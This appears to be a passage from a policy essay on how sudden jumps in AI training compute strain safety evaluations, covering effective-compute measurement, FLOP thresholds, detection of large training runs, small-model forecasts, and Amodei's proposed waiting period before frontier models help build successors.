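A half-trained model usually performs worse than its effective compute implies, contrary to what the reasoning above assumes. Training software changes a model's weights in fairly large steps for most of a run and in smaller ones toward the end, and the model improves noticeably during that last phase. A copy saved partway through, called a checkpoint, lacks both this improvement and the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools.

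If the day-20 checkpoint performs like a finished model with only twice the old one's effective compute, a developer that relies on performance won't see a fourfold increase until about day 40. To get a fairer result, the developer can copy the checkpoint, finish training the copy with small weight updates and give it some basic post-training. This takes extra chips and several days, and the result will still understate what the model could do after months of reinforcement learning.

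#### Measuring effective compute

Anthropic's 2025 policy measured effective compute by a model's performance on relevant tasks, and called the measurement an open research question.

Part of the problem is that a developer has to test a model to find out whether it's due for evaluation, and the tests are imprecise. If 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to a 15-fold increase in effective compute, an error of 2.5 points changes the estimate by a factor of 1.6. An apparent fourfold increase could be anything from 2.5-fold to 6.5-fold.

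Calculating effective compute from an assumed rate of algorithmic progress isn't much better. With training compute growing fivefold a year, an evaluation triggered by a fourfold increase in effective compute would be due after about seven months if algorithms improve twofold a year, but after three months if they improve 50-fold.

Anthropic's policy applied its measure to pretrained models, and the company had no good measure of what later training, such as reinforcement learning, added. It therefore required a new assessment after six months of improvements from later training. The first reasoning models gained a lot from reinforcement learning that used very little compute, and a trigger based on training compute alone would probably have missed those gains.

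But the part of effective compute that rises when a hardware shortage ends is the easiest part to measure. A developer knows how many chips it is giving a run and for how long, so before training starts it can calculate the FLOP and schedule the tests. A plain FLOP count leaves out better algorithms, so it's a poor guide to progress over several years, but it would still give reliable warning of the 20-fold run if the increase came mainly from chips. A FLOP threshold is therefore a sensible backstop, alongside a date and a review before staff get the model, with a test due at whichever comes first.

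#### More inference compute

New hardware can also make an existing model more dangerous without further training. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt. An evaluator who allows one attempt will usually see it fail. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts, and can tell when one works, will succeed at least once about 87% of the time.

A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so real attempts aren't fully independent and the true figure would be lower. The risk is still greater than the one-attempt test suggests. Anthropic doubled some usage limits the same day it leased Colossus 1. A rule based only on training compute or new releases would not have triggered a test.

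Testers can give a model several compute budgets and plot its success rate against budget. If the rate is still climbing at the largest budget tested, they should assume that a user with more compute could get the model to do more. A developer could also repeat the tests when it raises usage limits by a large amount.

### Signs before training starts

The earliest sign of a sudden increase in compute is usually the construction of a data center. A large data center is also hard to hide once it is running. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an older language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Colossus 1 has a capacity of 300 megawatts, 2,000 times as much. Power meters can detect a cluster of this size, and infrared cameras can pick up its heat.

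A data center's building and power use can't show what the cluster is doing. It draws a lot of power whether it is training a model, serving customers or simulating the climate, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as training. For example, Colossus 1 had been standing for well over a year when a lease changed which company could use its chips and for what.

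Contracts reveal some increases in compute that construction doesn't, but they may give much less notice. Anthropic expected to have all of Colossus 1 within weeks of announcing its lease.

Cloud providers know more than outside observers because they already record which chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up a customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. In one set of experiments, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from records such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work, and a customer can split a job among several providers.

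Counting operations on the chips themselves would be more direct. H100s already have counters that track FLOP, but engineers designed them for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, which would be too late for the clusters now under construction.

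None of these methods would detect a developer moving half of its inference chips to training. Only someone inside the company could notice that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, including to its training processes. If that access covers the schedule of large runs, the evaluators could learn about a sudden increase in training compute before it starts.

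#### Forecasts from small models

The developer can get a more specific warning by training a series of small models with the recipe it plans to use for the large one. It measures each model's performance, fits a curve to the results and extends the curve to the size of the planned run. OpenAI said in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that it had forecast the model's final prediction error using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much compute.

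If the full run takes 10²⁷ FLOP, training a model of that size takes 10²³ FLOP, which a thousand H100s could do in about three days. A developer could therefore make the forecast on its old hardware, months before the new cluster is ready.

But a specific dangerous skill, such as exploiting software flaws, is harder to forecast than prediction error. Small models may score zero on it, which leaves no curve to extend. Forecasts also have to account for reinforcement learning after pretraining. They are better for choosing when to test than for deciding to skip a test. If the top of the forecast range reaches a dangerous level, the developer should plan to stop the training run before the model could reach that level.

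### Setting aside time before a cluster starts work

All this suggests that a developer should reserve time for evaluation before a large new cluster begins its first big run. The obvious objection is that there is nothing to test yet. But a lot of the work doesn't need the new model:

- The developer can finish testing its best existing model, so that it has an up-to-date baseline.
- It can write harder tests. A test that the current model nearly passes will be useless for a model 16 months further along.
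- It can make forecasts from small models and choose the points in the run at which it will test or stop.
- It can assign chips and people to the tests, so that they don't have to compete with training later.

A developer that starts this work when it orders the chips may not have to delay anything. Chips take months to arrive and buildings take a year or more to construct, so the hardware shortage that slows researchers also gives evaluators time to prepare. Only a developer that hasn't finished preparing when the cluster is ready has to choose between waiting and starting unprepared.

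The cost of delaying a training run for tests depends on what the chips do in the meantime. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle for 30 days would waste about $144 million at $2 an hour each. Few developers would do that, because the chips could serve customers or run small experiments. Reserving 5% of the cluster for tests throughout a 100-day run would cost less, since the run would finish only about five days later.

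A month's delay also matters less when the increase in compute is very large, so the case for waiting is strongest then. With algorithms improving threefold a year, ten times the expected compute is equivalent to ten months of progress, and a month's delay would reduce the developer's lead to nine months. With only twice the expected compute, the same delay would remove a third of the lead.

A shortage of specialists may limit evaluations more than a shortage of chips. The people who test a model for biological or cyber risks can't do twice as many thorough evaluations because the company has a new data center, as Anthropic found when it tried to test every three months. Reserving their time for one run may mean less testing of another model that is already in use.

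Anthropic's latest delay is the closest real example. The company postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to at least January 2027, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Doing this work before the run is safer than doing it afterward, because nobody can steal or misuse the model before it exists.

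*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was at least six weeks, which Amodei considers very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that delays alone risks letting a competitor overtake it.

The biggest gain may come from a cluster's second or third run rather than its first, so a developer would have to set new test points for each large run until its models returned to the ordinary trend.

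### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei has also proposed a delay after training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests five principles for a law on frontier AI, including a waiting period before a developer can use a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. He recommended 60 to 90 days. The waiting period is meant to keep AI systems from improving their successors so quickly that people lose control of the process.

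Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh notes that Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work.

A 60-day wait would be long enough for either the month of testing in Anthropic's 2025 policy or the outside review in its current policy, which asks reviewers to comment on a risk report within 30 days. METR's recent assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so a study of that depth would need most of a 90-day wait. A 14-day wait would be too short for any of the three.

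The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude could be enough to reach an extreme level of ability once AI is improving itself. Even if all research stopped during the wait for each generation, the six waits would add up to only 84 days.

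Research wouldn't stop during the waiting period, because developers could keep using their previous model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal using a model of AI development from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

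But the wait should slow research more after a sudden jump. Gould and Bostock find only a short delay because the model researchers already have is only slightly worse than the new one. If a large cluster had produced a model ten months ahead of trend, researchers would lose much more by using the old one. A wait of fixed length would therefore slow research most when evaluators had the most to catch up on.

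Hardware would keep arriving during the waiting period. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, it has about 26% more after 60 days and 41% more after 90. The developer could also start training the next model with help from the old one. The waiting period limits how AI speeds up research, but would do little to limit the gains from new chips alone.

Gan also gives an example in which only the leading country delays using new models for research. The delay lowers that country's own risk of catastrophe but raises the world's risk if its rival keeps racing. It slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most capable, so the rival can catch up at a very dangerous time. The example is only illustrative, but it is a reason to prefer a rule that covers all the leading developers.

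Another part of Amodei's plan would better address a sudden increase in compute. According to Parekh, he wants developers to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. An assessment at the start of training could require what a developer should prepare before using a new cluster: a forecast, a list of stopping points and tests hard enough for the expected model.

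Any such law would have to define which models it covers. Anthropic's 14-day promise applies only to models that advance the frontier. Meta's models improved sharply in the year to April 2026 but stayed behind OpenAI's, so a similar promise from Meta might not have covered them. A jump like that can leave a developer's safeguards badly out of date even when another company already has a better model.
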